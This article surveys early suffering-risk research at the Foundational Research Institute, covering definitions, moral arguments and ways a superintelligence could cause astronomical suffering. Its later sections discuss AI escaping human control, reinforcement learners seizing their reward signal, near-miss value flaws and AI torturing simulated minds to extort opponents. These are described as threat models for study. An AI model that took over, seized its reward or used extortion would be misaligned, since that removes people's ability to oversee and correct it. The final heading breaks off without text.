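# Early research on suffering risks at the Foundational Research Institute, 2016 to 2019

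## The Foundational Research Institute and its definition of a suffering risk

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of an event that would cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. The idea took shape at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a small research group in Berlin. FRI belonged to the Effective Altruism Foundation, one of the effective altruism movement's charities in Germany and Switzerland. People in this movement try to find out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and time.

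Brian Tomasik, an essayist on ethics, animal welfare and artificial intelligence, helped found the institute. Lukas Gloor set priorities for the Effective Altruism Foundation and helped coin the term "s-risk", according to *Launching the EAF Fund*, the foundation's late 2018 announcement of a fund for s-risk work. Gloor wrote the institute's founding essay with David Althaus and its main academic paper with Kaj Sotala. Max Daniel presented the idea to the wider effective altruism movement, Tobias Baumann sorted s-risks into types, and Caspar Oesterheld worked on decision theory and cooperation.

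In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation moved its headquarters to London and decided to bring all its s-risk work under one brand. In its plans for 2020, the Foundation explained that staff found the FRI name "too grandiose and confusing" for the research behind it, and that outsiders had complained about it unprompted. People also easily confused the Foundation's own name with that of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Staff expected to announce a new name in January 2020, and the group became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) early that year.

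### Where the idea started

FRI's researchers built on the concept of existential risk, or x-risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002 for outcomes that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the obvious example, but human survival under a permanent tyranny would also qualify.

Much of the writing on existential risk concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. Such a system might make it possible to settle space. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. Roughly 10^11 humans have lived so far. If even a tiny share of the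 future minds led wretched lives, their combined suffering would far exceed all the suffering in recorded history.

The group also held suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. On a mild version, it might take ten units of happiness to make up for one unit of misery, while on a strict version no amount of happiness makes up for torture. In the founding essay, *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), Althaus and Gloor call this ratio of happiness to misery a person's normative exchange rate. They credit Tomasik with having "essentially coined" the term for the risks themselves in his 2013 essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*.

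### The wording and its revision

Althaus and Gloor published their essay in September 2016, and its online text has changed since. Other texts quote the original definition, including the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risk FAQ* (2017). Althaus and Gloor defined s-risks as "events that would bring about suffering on an astronomical scale", with that suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

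A year later Sotala and Gloor kept the comparison but added the word "severe", defining an s-risk as a risk of an adverse outcome with "severe suffering on an astronomical scale". Without that word, the risk of a large enough number of mild headaches would qualify as an s-risk.

The current text defines s-risks as risks of events that would cause a "cosmically significant" amount of suffering, and it counts an amount as significant if it is large compared with expected future suffering. It no longer mentions Earth's history or uses the word "severe". Expected suffering is the average amount of suffering across possible futures, weighted by each future's probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk narrows the comparison to "expected action-relevant suffering", because the suffering that people can influence may be tiny compared with the suffering they cannot.

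The new definition was probably added after August 2019, the date of the last edit listed on the essay's page. Somebody must have edited the page after that date, because it mentions the Center on Long-Term Risk, a name that did not yet exist in August 2019. The staff member who announced the new wording in the discussion under the fund's launch post also wrote on behalf of "CLR". In May 2019, *Nonconscious Cognitive Suffering* (Umbrello and Sorgner, 2019) still gave the comparison with Earth's past as FRI's definition.

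The best evidence of the reason comes from the same discussion. The fund's mission statement had equated s-risks with worst cases. A reader objected by quoting an illustration from the essay, in which an event leads to a future with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones. The reader considered that future "a pretty amazing outcome" and not something to prevent. One of the fund's managers replied that the view was common, promised to change the mission statement, and added that the team was already thinking about a new definition because of similar feedback. The manager suggested reserving the term for the few per cent of scenarios that account for most of the future's expected suffering.

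The Foundation's 2019 communication guidelines may also explain the new definition. Staff drew them up alongside a companion set by Nick Beckstead, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder. They advised authors to write about pessimistic views of the future with more nuance, to stress moral uncertainty and cooperation, and to anticipate misunderstandings. The new definition fits that advice well, but the Effective Altruism Foundation did not mention it when describing the guidelines, and the fund manager attributed the rethink to readers' complaints. It seems more likely that the guidelines and the definition both arose because people who worked on extinction risk kept finding the old language off-putting and the Foundation wanted to work with them.

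### Fates worse than extinction

Bostrom had sorted risks on a grid. One side is scope, or how many individuals a bad outcome affects. The other is severity, or how bad the outcome is for each of them. A single death has personal scope and terminal severity, and human extinction combines the same severity with global scope. In a 2013 version of the chart Bostrom allowed for a severity beyond terminal, which he labelled "hellish", but he placed no concrete outcomes there. Sotala and Gloor filled in the column:

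| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction | Global hellscape |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death | Extended torture, then death |

Sotala and Gloor argue for the top right corner by analogy with the bottom right. People commonly accept that some fates are worse than death. In one survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, a majority considered incontinence, reliance on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed to be worse than death. Sotala and Gloor concede that such answers are predictions about a condition rather than reports from people experiencing it, but they point out that some people in countries with legal euthanasia do choose to die. This is decent evidence about individuals, but a civilisation has no single point of view from which to prefer its own end, so the analogy only works together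 with some way of adding up lives.

Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk to effective altruists in Boston, used the same grid to call s-risks "the worst existential risks". This followed from his definition, which gave them the largest possible scope and severity. An s-risk could affect all sentient life in the universe, whereas extinction would affect all future human generations. An s-risk would also add things that anyone would want to avoid, as well as removing what is valuable. Daniel put the severity at roughly the level of factory farming. He opened with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man breaks the will of a digital copy of a woman by making her endure months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. Her suffering is hellish, but it is not an s-risk because it happens to only one mind. Daniel also warned that people should not decide what to work on just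 because a risk is "worst" in this sense, since a terrible risk may be improbable or impossible to reduce.

### Three kinds of suffering outcome

To add up lives, Sotala and Gloor use a deliberately simple calculus: a predominantly happy life scores +1, a predominantly unhappy life −1, and no life at all 0. They then distinguish three outcomes. In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of the population at some time suffers hellishly, and that fraction is large enough to overwhelm all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across everyone who will ever live. One future can fall under several of these headings, but some invented populations show that they do come apart:

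| Population | Astronomical | Net | Pan-generational net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 people at all times, of whom 10^25 are in agony and the rest happy | Yes | No | No |
| 900 miserable and 100 happy survivors of a war, followed by a million happy descendants | No | Yes | No |
| For 1,000 years, 600 happy people who live to 100 beside 400 miserable people who die at 10 | No | No | Yes |
| 10^25 miserable people and never a happy one | Yes | Yes | Yes |

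In the third row, if a birth replaces every death, the thousand years contain about 6,000 happy lives and 40,000 miserable ones, even though the happy outnumber the miserable on any given day.

One weakness is that only the astronomical type includes size in its definition, so the small populations in the middle rows fit their types but are nowhere near s-risks. Sotala and Gloor evidently had spacefaring populations in mind throughout. The other weakness is that the calculus counts individuals. They write that classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, would want to avoid pan-generational outcomes under all circumstances. But the third row contains 600,000 happy years and 400,000 miserable ones, and a utilitarian who counts years and takes the happiness to be as intense as the misery would call that history good.

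### The line between s-risk and x-risk

A painless extinction that leaves an empty universe is an existential risk but not an s-risk. S-risks that are not existential risks are harder to classify, and Althaus and Gloor's illustration of 10^25 unhappy beings is one example. The original essay described an event "leading to" a future with both happy and unhappy beings, which made that entire future seem like the thing to prevent. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's current version, the event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. The essay classes this as an s-risk but not an existential risk.

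By Bostrom's estimate for a single star, the event would fill one star system with misery while ten billion others flourish. If happiness and suffering count equally, it would cancel one ten-billionth of the future's value. That is not a drastic loss of potential, so the authors' classification holds. They concede only that the future would have been even better if those beings had been happy.

But the result depends on the exchange rate. For anyone who needs more than ten billion units of happiness to make up for one of suffering, that whole future is worse than nothing and seems to have little potential left. Daniel added a passage to the text of his talk, updated in June 2019, on a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. An exchange rate of just over three to one makes that universe worse than nothing. So the overlap between s-risks and x-risks depends on the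 moral view that a person reads into Bostrom's word "potential". Some s-risks count as "the worst existential risks" on every view, and others only on some.

### How s-risks come about

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) classified the risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of otherwise desirable activities. A civilisation might run vast numbers of simulations for research without noticing or caring that the minds inside them suffer. Agential s-risks arise when someone causes suffering on purpose. One side in a conflict might threaten mass torture to extort concessions from a compassionate opponent, then carry out the threat. Natural s-risks occur without any agent causing them. If life has evolved on billions of planets, animals on all of them may be starving and eating one another as they do on Earth.

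Daniel had divided suffering risks differently the year before, into evil intent, accident and conflict. He separated conflict from malice because a party to a conflict may cause suffering that it does not want for its own sake. Baumann's agential class combines the two. This is tidier but obscures a difference that matters for prevention, since an agent that tortures as a bargaining tactic may stop if it gets a better bargain, while a sadist will not. Daniel's list had no category for natural suffering. The word "risk" fits that category least well, because the suffering may already be happening, and the category matters in practice only if somebody could one day intervene.

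### Absolute and relative definitions

The relative and absolute definitions do not cover the same events. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Foundation's announcement went through the possible readings. To follow these, let S be the suffering an event would cause, p the probability of the event, and R the expected suffering from everything else. Expected future suffering is then pS + R.

If an s-risk were an event whose occurrence would raise that expectation by a lot, a nearly certain catastrophe would not be an s-risk. The rise is (1 − p)S, which is only a billionth of S when the catastrophe is 99.9999999 per cent certain. The commenter rightly found this absurd. It works better to compare S with the whole expectation, pS + R, or simply with R.

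Under both repairs, whether one event is an s-risk depends on how likely people think other events are, as the commenter also noticed. Suppose that the only danger besides the event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings is one that would create 10^33. If the chance of the larger event is one in 10^12, it adds 10^21 to the expected number of unhappy beings, and the smaller event far exceeds that. If new evidence raises the chance to one in a hundred, the larger event adds 10^31. The smaller event is now a millionth of the expected number and presumably stops being an s-risk, though nothing about it has changed. Under the absolute definition, it qualifies in both cases. The essay's example is therefore an s-risk under the new definition only on certain assumptions about the rest of the future, which the essay does not state.

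The definitions also differ on smaller disasters. If humanity seemed sure to die out within a century without leaving Earth, expected future suffering would be modest. A disaster that caused much less suffering than has already occurred could then be "significant", even though the word "cosmically" suggests a larger scale.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses a similar choice, whether to define existential catastrophe *ex post*, by how things actually turn out, or *ex ante*, by how it changes expectations beforehand. FRI's original definition of an s-risk was *ex post*, while the later definition measures an outcome against an *ex ante* standard. This makes the later definition poor for labelling a kind of event but better for setting priorities, because it excludes suffering that is negligible relative to the suffering people can still affect.

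Definitions of s-risks still vary. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, CLR's introduction to the subject, uses the relative definition. The current version of Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) also uses it, in place of the 2016 wording it once had. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which publishes the FAQ, still introduces s-risks elsewhere on its site as risks of "suffering on an astronomical scale".

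## The argument for giving suffering risks priority

Calling a future an s-risk does not show that anyone should work on preventing it. Althaus and Gloor made the case for doing so in 2016. They did not number their premises, but the argument has four:

1. Severity: on many moral views, some futures full of suffering are as bad as extinction or worse.
2. Probability: such futures are likely enough to deserve attention.
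3. Tractability: people alive today can make them less likely or less bad.
4. Neglectedness: hardly anyone is trying, so extra effort should go a long way.

They concluded that people who want to improve the long-term future should put more resources into reducing s-risks. Sotala and Gloor relied only on severity, probability and tractability, and concluded that reducing s-risks is about as important as preventing extinction.

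### How different moral views rank the outcomes

Sotala and Gloor considered how each of the main families of moral theory would judge their three types of suffering outcome. Aggregative theories add up how well things go for individuals.

| Moral view | Astronomical or net suffering | Pan-generational net suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Bad, but acceptable as the unavoidable price of more happiness | Avoid under all circumstances |
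| Other aggregative theories | Bad, though many could accept it as a necessary evil | Avoid |
| Rights-based theories | Bad if it violates a right, such as a right to good treatment or to autonomy | The same |
| Suffering-focused views | Important to avoid, even if that means forgoing happiness | The same |

Classical utilitarians may consider 10^20 happy lives exactly as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. They may also agree with Bostrom that leaving the universe unsettled wastes an enormous amount of potential value, and be willing to settle it even if doing so creates huge numbers of sufferers.

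People hold suffering-focused views for several reasons. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Some people would rather help a million people in pain than bring ten million happy people into existence. Epicureans and many Buddhists regard happiness as the absence of suffering, which leaves little reason to create new happy people.

These views also have problems. Sotala and Gloor quote Greaves on how hard it is to build an acceptable theory around neutrality towards creating happy people. They also chose not to survey the intuitions that count against prioritising s-risks. Their ranking therefore shows that almost everyone has some reason to prevent s-risks, but not that s-risks should come first. When preventing suffering conflicts with preventing extinction, only the suffering-focused views clearly favour preventing suffering.

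Sotala and Gloor make a better point about maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom rejected maximin because, if extinction is the worst case, following the rule would mean partying as if there were no tomorrow. They reply that some outcomes are worse than extinction, so following it would mean trying to prevent those. That answers Bostrom, but maximin still ignores probability, so anyone who followed it strictly would spend everything on preventing the worst conceivable future, however unlikely.

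### Lottery tickets and exchange rates

Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket leads to a possible future. A few tickets win a utopia that almost anyone would welcome. Others lead to futures with great happiness and some serious suffering, and the bad ones lead to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Reducing extinction risk buys more tickets but doesn't improve the odds on any of them.

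Whether the future has positive expected value depends on a person's normative exchange rate between happiness and suffering, N, which is the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. If H is the expected happiness in the future and S the expected suffering, the future is worth H − N × S, which is positive only when H/S is greater than N.

Two people who agree on every fact about the future can still disagree about whether preventing extinction is good, because they may use different exchange rates between happiness and suffering. Suppose the future holds ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If one unit of happiness is enough to offset one unit of suffering, the total for every ten units of happiness is 10 − 1 = 9, and extinction would be a great loss. If offsetting one unit of suffering takes 100 units of happiness, the total is 10 − 100 = −90,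 and preventing extinction makes things worse.

Most tickets can also be bad even when the average ratio of happiness to suffering is 10 to 1. If 99 out of 100 tickets hold one unit of suffering each and the other holds 990 units of happiness, there is still ten times as much happiness as suffering in total. Althaus and Gloor suspect the real future is a little like this. They expect more happiness than suffering overall, plausibly quite a lot more, but think most of the happiness comes from a few unlikely scenarios.

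Some prominent effective altruists had privately put the ratio of future happiness to suffering at a million to one. If so, the future would be hugely positive even if suffering counted 100 times as much as happiness. A moderately suffering-focused person would therefore need a much gloomier forecast to conclude that the future isn't worth the risk, but someone who thinks no happiness can outweigh torture would not.

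The rule also treats an empty universe as worth zero, and it covers only measures that affect whether there is a future at all. Althaus and Gloor admit that many measures also affect how good that future is. Greater global stability plausibly makes humanity more likely both to survive and to do well. Disaster shelters might let survivors rebuild, but with worse values and fiercer arms races.

### How likely s-risks are

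Althaus and Gloor argue that there are many scenarios in which astronomical suffering occurs and only one needs to come true, even though any single scenario sounds far-fetched. They cite psychological research on the disjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone, although it can't be.

The argument is easiest to check with invented numbers. Suppose there are ten pathways to an s-risk. If they are independent and each has a 2 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. The total changes if the pathways depend on one another:

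| Assumption | Chance of each pathway | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pathways | 2% | 18.3% |
| All need a premise with a 30% chance of being true, and each has a 2% chance if it is | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| All need that premise, but each has a 2% chance overall | 2% | 15.0% |
| All happen together or not at all | 2% | 2% |

A shared premise can cut the total probability from 18 to 5.5 per cent, mostly because it cuts the probability of each pathway from 2 to 0.6 per cent. If the 2 per cent estimates already accounted for the chance that the premise is false, the total only falls to 15 per cent. So the main danger is that people forget the premise when they judge the pathways one at a time.

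One premise the pathways might share is that computer programs can suffer. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, an undated essay, argues that the pathways do not "stand or fall together", since industrial animal farming and authoritarian control would remain dangerous even if digital minds were impossible. This is a fair reply, but farming and authoritarian control could probably cause suffering on an astronomical scale only with large-scale space settlement, which is another shared premise.

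The same essay addresses the worry that s-risks are a case of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for 100 dollars and promises an infinite sum in return. Anyone who takes tiny probabilities seriously seems bound to pay. The essay answers that the chance of an s-risk is too large to dismiss like the stranger's promise, although nobody can calculate it precisely.

Althaus and Gloor also appeal to unknown unknowns. They argue that it would take enormous amounts of evidence to justify a ratio of happiness to suffering of a million to one, because any doubt about one's picture of the future moves the estimate towards an even split. This is right up to a point. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the picture is wrong, and a wrong picture means equal happiness and suffering in a future of the same size, the ratio falls from a million to about 200. That is a huge correction,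 but the future is still worthwhile at an exchange rate of 100.

They suspect that optimists are biased too. People tend to overestimate the chance of good events, and thinking about vast suffering every day is depressing. Preventing extinction also appeals to people's wish to save themselves and their families. These are good reasons to distrust a confident optimist, but they do not establish the right estimate.

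The historical evidence is stronger. Evolution filled the world with suffering animals without any intent. Technology helped humans ship close to 12 million Africans into slavery and slaughter about 68 billion animals for food in 2012 alone, as Sotala and Gloor point out. These cases show that indifference and efficiency can produce suffering on a large scale. They all happened on one planet, though, so they are weaker evidence about whether such suffering will spread to others.

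Sotala and Gloor also report three arguments for optimism, including Bostrom's 2003 argument that a civilisation able to settle space would probably be able to make its members' lives worth living, and the argument that nobody wants things to go badly for its own sake. They reply that people don't always do what they are able to do, and give the example that 795 million people go hungry while a third of all food is wasted. Bostrom himself later warned that competition and evolution might eliminate every form of life worth caring about.

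The effective altruist Ben West argued in 2017 that people are "not evil, just lazy". They farm animals cruelly because it is the cheapest way to get meat, and they will stop when growing meat from cells becomes cheaper. Machines reduced the demand for slaves in much the same way. West granted that his argument was not conclusive, since the easiest way to build a realistic game world might be to fill it with characters who can suffer. His argument gives a reason to expect familiar cruelties to fade, but only if the cheapest technology also causes the least suffering.

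Carl Shulman's argument from 2012 is the most ambitious. Civilisations might build computers that produce as much pleasure, or as much pain, as possible from each unit of energy. Suppose these computers use 1 per cent of a civilisation's energy and produce a thousand times as much feeling per unit as ordinary life. If 60 per cent of them produce pleasure and 40 per cent produce pain, the total is positive even if all ordinary life is miserable. A slight preference for kindness could therefore be enough to make the future good overall.

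Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes net suffering less likely, unless a single uncaring power rules and prevents the pleasure. But the same technology makes astronomical suffering more likely, because someone could build the pain-producing computers to extort concessions from people who care. In the example, those computers cause about four times as much suffering as all of ordinary life could.

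The philosopher Knutsson (2017) doubted that it is meaningful to ask whether pleasure and pain require the same energy. The question is like asking whether a unit of fear requires as much energy as a unit of pride, when nobody has defined the units. Magnus Vinding, writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2022, questioned whether the best pleasure would be as intense as the worst pain, since there may be nothing better than complete contentment. These objections undermine Shulman's confidence in symmetry, but they do not show that the same energy would produce more intense pain than pleasure.

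Symmetry is also a problem for Althaus and Gloor, who concede that an indifferent AI could create happy minds by accident as easily as unhappy ones. They reply that the risks still outweigh the benefits for anyone who gives suffering some priority. This is a moral claim, and it doesn't show that suffering is more likely. They also argue that people value only a narrow range of things, so accidents are more likely to produce something bad than something good.

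Sotala and Gloor call s-risks comparable to extinction in both probability and severity, but they do not estimate either probability. Daniel similarly told the Boston audience that s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. But in 2023 DiGiovanni, writing for the same organisation, said that the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than human extinction. The arguments better support this more modest view, because they make s-risks hard to dismiss but do not show that they are about as likely as extinction.

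### Whether bad outcomes are easier to avoid

Althaus and Gloor admit that if people who care about both happiness and suffering control the future, there may be more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. They hope that preventing suffering still deserves priority because it is more tractable. Only a small share of possible outcomes contain vast happiness without vast suffering, and avoiding the bad outcomes is arguably easier than reaching one of these.

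This may well be true, but it does not show where effort does the most good. If the worst outcomes are rare, most people will avoid them without trying. Suppose the chance of an s-risk is 1 per cent. Removing it lowers that chance by one percentage point, while raising the chance of utopia from 10 to 12 per cent is a change of two points. A suffering-focused person might still prefer to remove the s-risk because it is so severe, but not because it is easier to remove.

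The disjunction argument adds to the problem, because the more ways there are for an s-risk to happen, the less any single safeguard achieves. With ten independent pathways at 2 per cent each, permanently closing one lowers the total risk only from 18.3 to 16.6 per cent. Work on something that many pathways share, such as the goals of powerful AI systems, looks much more promising.

DiGiovanni says it is unclear whether s-risks are more solvable than other long-term problems. Preventing them may take only part of the work needed to control AI fully, but that part has to be hard or obscure enough that others would not do it anyway. Another objection, from cluelessness, is that nobody can tell which actions today will reduce suffering in the distant future. DiGiovanni's answer is to look for near-term events that could lock in good or bad conditions for a very long time. This requires forecasting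 less far ahead, but someone still has to work out which conditions lead to s-risks.

*Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, also starts from the idea that a near-ideal future is fragile and hard to reach, but presents this as a reason to work on reaching it.

### How neglected the problem is

Althaus and Gloor wrote that FRI was the only organisation focused mainly on s-risks, so they expected to find easy opportunities that nobody had taken. The field is still small. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an introductory page on the AI Alignment Forum, counts two organisations in effective altruism that focus mainly on s-risk research. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page now lists 140 outputs from 2009 to 2026, so the easiest opportunities are probably gone.

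DiGiovanni adds that a problem can look more neglected than it is. For example, reducing political polarisation may help prevent s-risks, and many people work on that for other reasons. Neglectedness is therefore a better argument for specialised work that only people worried about s-risks would do.

### Compromise with people who work to prevent extinction

The lottery argument could lead a strongly suffering-focused person to oppose efforts to save humanity. Althaus and Gloor firmly reject this. They write that other people's values often have their own legitimacy, and that the two groups should divide the work, with one making sure that humanity has a future and the other dealing with what could go wrong in it. Both would do better by cooperating than by fighting, since most people pay little attention to the long-term future.

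Moral uncertainty also supports giving s-risks priority. Althaus and Gloor suggest imagining a parliament in which each moral view has votes in proportion to how plausible it seems. This parliament would devote considerable resources to reducing s-risks even if suffering-focused members were a minority, and would also favor keeping humanity's options open.

Gloor worked out the practical consequences in a 2018 essay on downside-focused values, meaning views that in practice recommend making bad things less likely. Gloor thought a view becomes downside-focused when it gives extreme suffering roughly 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as much weight as the best possible happiness. For people with such views, preventing pandemics and nuclear war is unpromising and possibly harmful. Civilisation would probably recover from most such disasters, but preventing them would still make space settlement about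 10 to 20 per cent more likely.

AI differs from other extinction risks because a superintelligence that wiped out humanity might settle space itself. Preventing that kind of extinction mostly replaces one uncertain future in space with another. Gloor therefore ranked AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals people intend, well above other work on extinction. Gloor thought alignment work would be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers paid little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they took care to avoid them. The main worry was a near miss, in which an AI's goals are close to human values but contain a disastrous flaw. Gloor also ranked AI policy and strategy very high, because slower and more cooperative development would help people with almost any values. DiGiovanni was later more cautious and thought it unlikely that alignment work robustly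 reduces s-risks.

Some people argue that even those who are unsure about their values should put survival first, because wiser descendants can decide later not to settle space. Gloor replied that this option protects suffering-focused values only in futures where careful, compassionate people are in charge, which are the futures that need the least protection. This is a strong reply, although Gloor accepted that keeping options open has some value.

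### Whether anyone may take the risk

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) asks whether it is acceptable to impose these risks on other people at all, rather than adding up happiness and suffering. On this approach, exposing someone to a risk is harder to justify if the possible harm is extreme, the person has not consented and somebody else stands to gain. It is harder still if the gain is a "pure benefit", one that does not reduce anything bad. For example, a driver may speed a little to get an injured stranger to hospital, but not to make a passenger's pleasure more intense.

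Settling space to create happy lives looks bad by this test because future people cannot consent. The victims of a terrible future would also probably never have existed in a good one, so they would have had no chance at the benefits. Knutsson concludes that people should generally prevent extinction only in ways that reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

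This is more demanding for people who work on extinction than what Althaus and Gloor proposed. Almost anything that keeps humanity alive also keeps space settlement possible, so a strict reading would rule out much work on pandemics. The analysis also depends on treating the absence of future happiness as no loss, or at most the loss of a pure benefit. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists but says the argument does not depend on this doubt. Still, anyone who thinks an empty universe would be a tragedy will reject the comparison with the speeding driver.

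Knutsson expects the main objection to s-risk work to be that something else matters more, such as helping people who are suffering now. One suggestion is to do both by helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences. That would relieve suffering today and might discourage future wars, which could lead to s-risks or extinction.

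## Superintelligent AI as a cause of suffering, and safety aimed at the worst outcomes

In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argued that an AI that escaped human control could cause far more suffering in some cases than in others. At the time, most writers on superintelligent AI treated human extinction as the worst possible outcome. To reach a utopia, the right people would have to build the first superintelligence, know which values to give it and how to program them, and guard against many failures that are hard to foresee. People who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes might not need to get all of this right.

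### Three types of bad outcome

Gloor's first type is controlled AI with bad goals, where the builders get the AI they wanted but their aims are cruel or careless. They might care only about humans, or want to punish sinners. They might give every living person a galaxy to rule without restrictions, and some of those people would be sadists. Even a classical utilitarian AI could cause a lot of suffering if preventing it meant delaying the creation of happy minds. Gloor guessed that such an AI might be able to avoid most of this suffering by giving up at most 15 per cent of the happiness.

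The second type is the near miss, in which the builders try to give an AI good values but make a mistake. For example, they might tell it to fill the universe with happy beings but describe the conditions for happiness wrongly, so that the beings are miserable. An AI could also have the right values but act on badly flawed assumptions about the world.

The third type is uncontrolled AI, with goals that nobody intended. The usual example is a "paperclip maximizer", which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Such an AI would cause suffering as a side effect of building workers, running simulations and fighting wars with other AIs.

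Drawing on an idea from Shulman, Gloor thought that an AI with easily satisfied goals might be worse in this respect than a maximizer. One example is a "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep one paperclip safe. A maximizer gives up paperclips whenever it uses resources for research or simulations, so it stops when more research would lose more paperclips than it gains. A protector has no other use for its resources. It might devote a whole galaxy to simulating possible alien attackers, even if this raised the paperclip's chance of survival by only one in a trillion.

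The argument works only if more computation always makes the paperclip a little safer, and if the computation involves minds that can suffer. Gloor also conceded that protectors might be easier to compromise with. The argument still led Gloor to consider safety work on reinforcement learners particularly promising. These systems learn by maximizing a reward signal, and they might seize control of that signal and then behave like protectors.

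### Suffering subroutines

Sotala and Gloor developed these scenarios into three mechanisms. The first is the suffering subroutine, a worker robot or program that suffers while doing its job. Pain steers animals away from harm, and probably all vertebrates can feel it, so it may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. If it were also the most efficient way to control workers, a superintelligence indifferent to suffering would use it. An AI that ruled alone would also lack the evolutionary reasons humans had to develop empathy.

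These workers might have little happiness to make up for their pain. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as running away, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI that supplied everything its workers needed for their tasks and aimed to stay in charge might have little reason to give them positive emotions.

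This can happen only if artificial workers are able to suffer. The simpler a suffering program can be, the more of them an indifferent AI would create by accident. Suffering subroutines would be rarer if suffering required a specific kind of self-model, a possibility that Sotala and Gloor take from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. Tomasik's view, at the other extreme, is that any negative feedback might involve some suffering. Sotala described this view in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), but he was more optimistic about separating negative feedback from suffering.

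The main objection is that pain may not be the most efficient design. Evolution could only modify existing nervous systems, whereas a superintelligence could design its workers from scratch. The philosopher David Pearce has argued that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", feeling less happy when something goes wrong but never suffering. To separate pain from suffering, Sotala cited pain asymbolia, a condition in which people recognise pain but do not mind it. This shows that humans can feel pain without suffering, but not that a mind without suffering would avoid damage equally well.

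DiGiovanni notes that if minds that barely suffer are very easy to design, this kind of s-risk is unlikely by default. But an indifferent AI would choose a painful design if it were even slightly more efficient. Nobody knows which design would be more efficient, and in a 2016 report Gloor wrote only that evolution's example "weakly suggests" that some of the easiest ways to build minds allow suffering.

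### Mind crime and flawed realization

Mind crime, a term from Bostrom, is the mistreatment of minds inside a computer. A superintelligence might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations to study human psychology, and delete them afterwards. It might also simulate the evolution of life to estimate how common aliens are, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals many times. It could also torture simulated minds to extort something from an opponent.

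This pathway requires that simulated minds can be conscious and that the AI needs simulations detailed enough to produce such minds. The second condition is doubtful, since people forecast elections without simulating voters' brains, and a superintelligence might find similar shortcuts. The objection about efficient design is weaker here, because an AI predicting how frightened people behave can't replace their fear with something more pleasant without risking the accuracy of the result.

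Flawed realization, also Bostrom's term, is close to what Gloor called a near miss. The flaw could be one that people once shared. Some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, which they thought mattered more than the mother's pain. An AI that learned its values from human history might give too much weight to such ideas, or to the many traditions that celebrate cruelty.

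This mechanism depends less on digital consciousness, because an AI with the goal of filling the universe with life could create biological beings. It also doesn't require pain to be useful, because the suffering would be part of what the AI was trying to create or would follow from its mistaken idea of a good life. Sotala and Gloor warn that a small change to a recipe for utopia could lead to much more suffering than goals completely unlike human ones. That is plausible for some changes, but many others would presumably just make utopia a bit worse.

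### Superintelligence as a cure

Sotala and Gloor also thought that a superintelligence with the right values could prevent suffering caused by competition or cruelty. Bostrom had imagined an economy of digital copies of human minds, called uploads, in which anxious or unhappy workers are the most productive, so anyone who insisted on happy workers would go out of business. The economist Robin Hanson expected uploads to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor replied that this requires economic pressure to favor well-being.

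Cruelty is the other danger. Romans watched gladiators kill each other for entertainment, and many people still want criminals to suffer. With better technology, a society could keep prisoners alive and torture them forever. There could also be a great many of the game characters that West worried about, since players already kill thousands in a single game.

A superintelligence could stop all this if it became a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. Sotala and Gloor considered other routes to a singleton, such as a world government, unlikely in the near future. But this solution requires the same concentration of power that makes a flawed AI so dangerous, since nobody could overrule a singleton with the wrong values. The solution is attractive only if the chance of a near miss is low, and Sotala and Gloor did not estimate that chance.

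### What worst-case AI safety means

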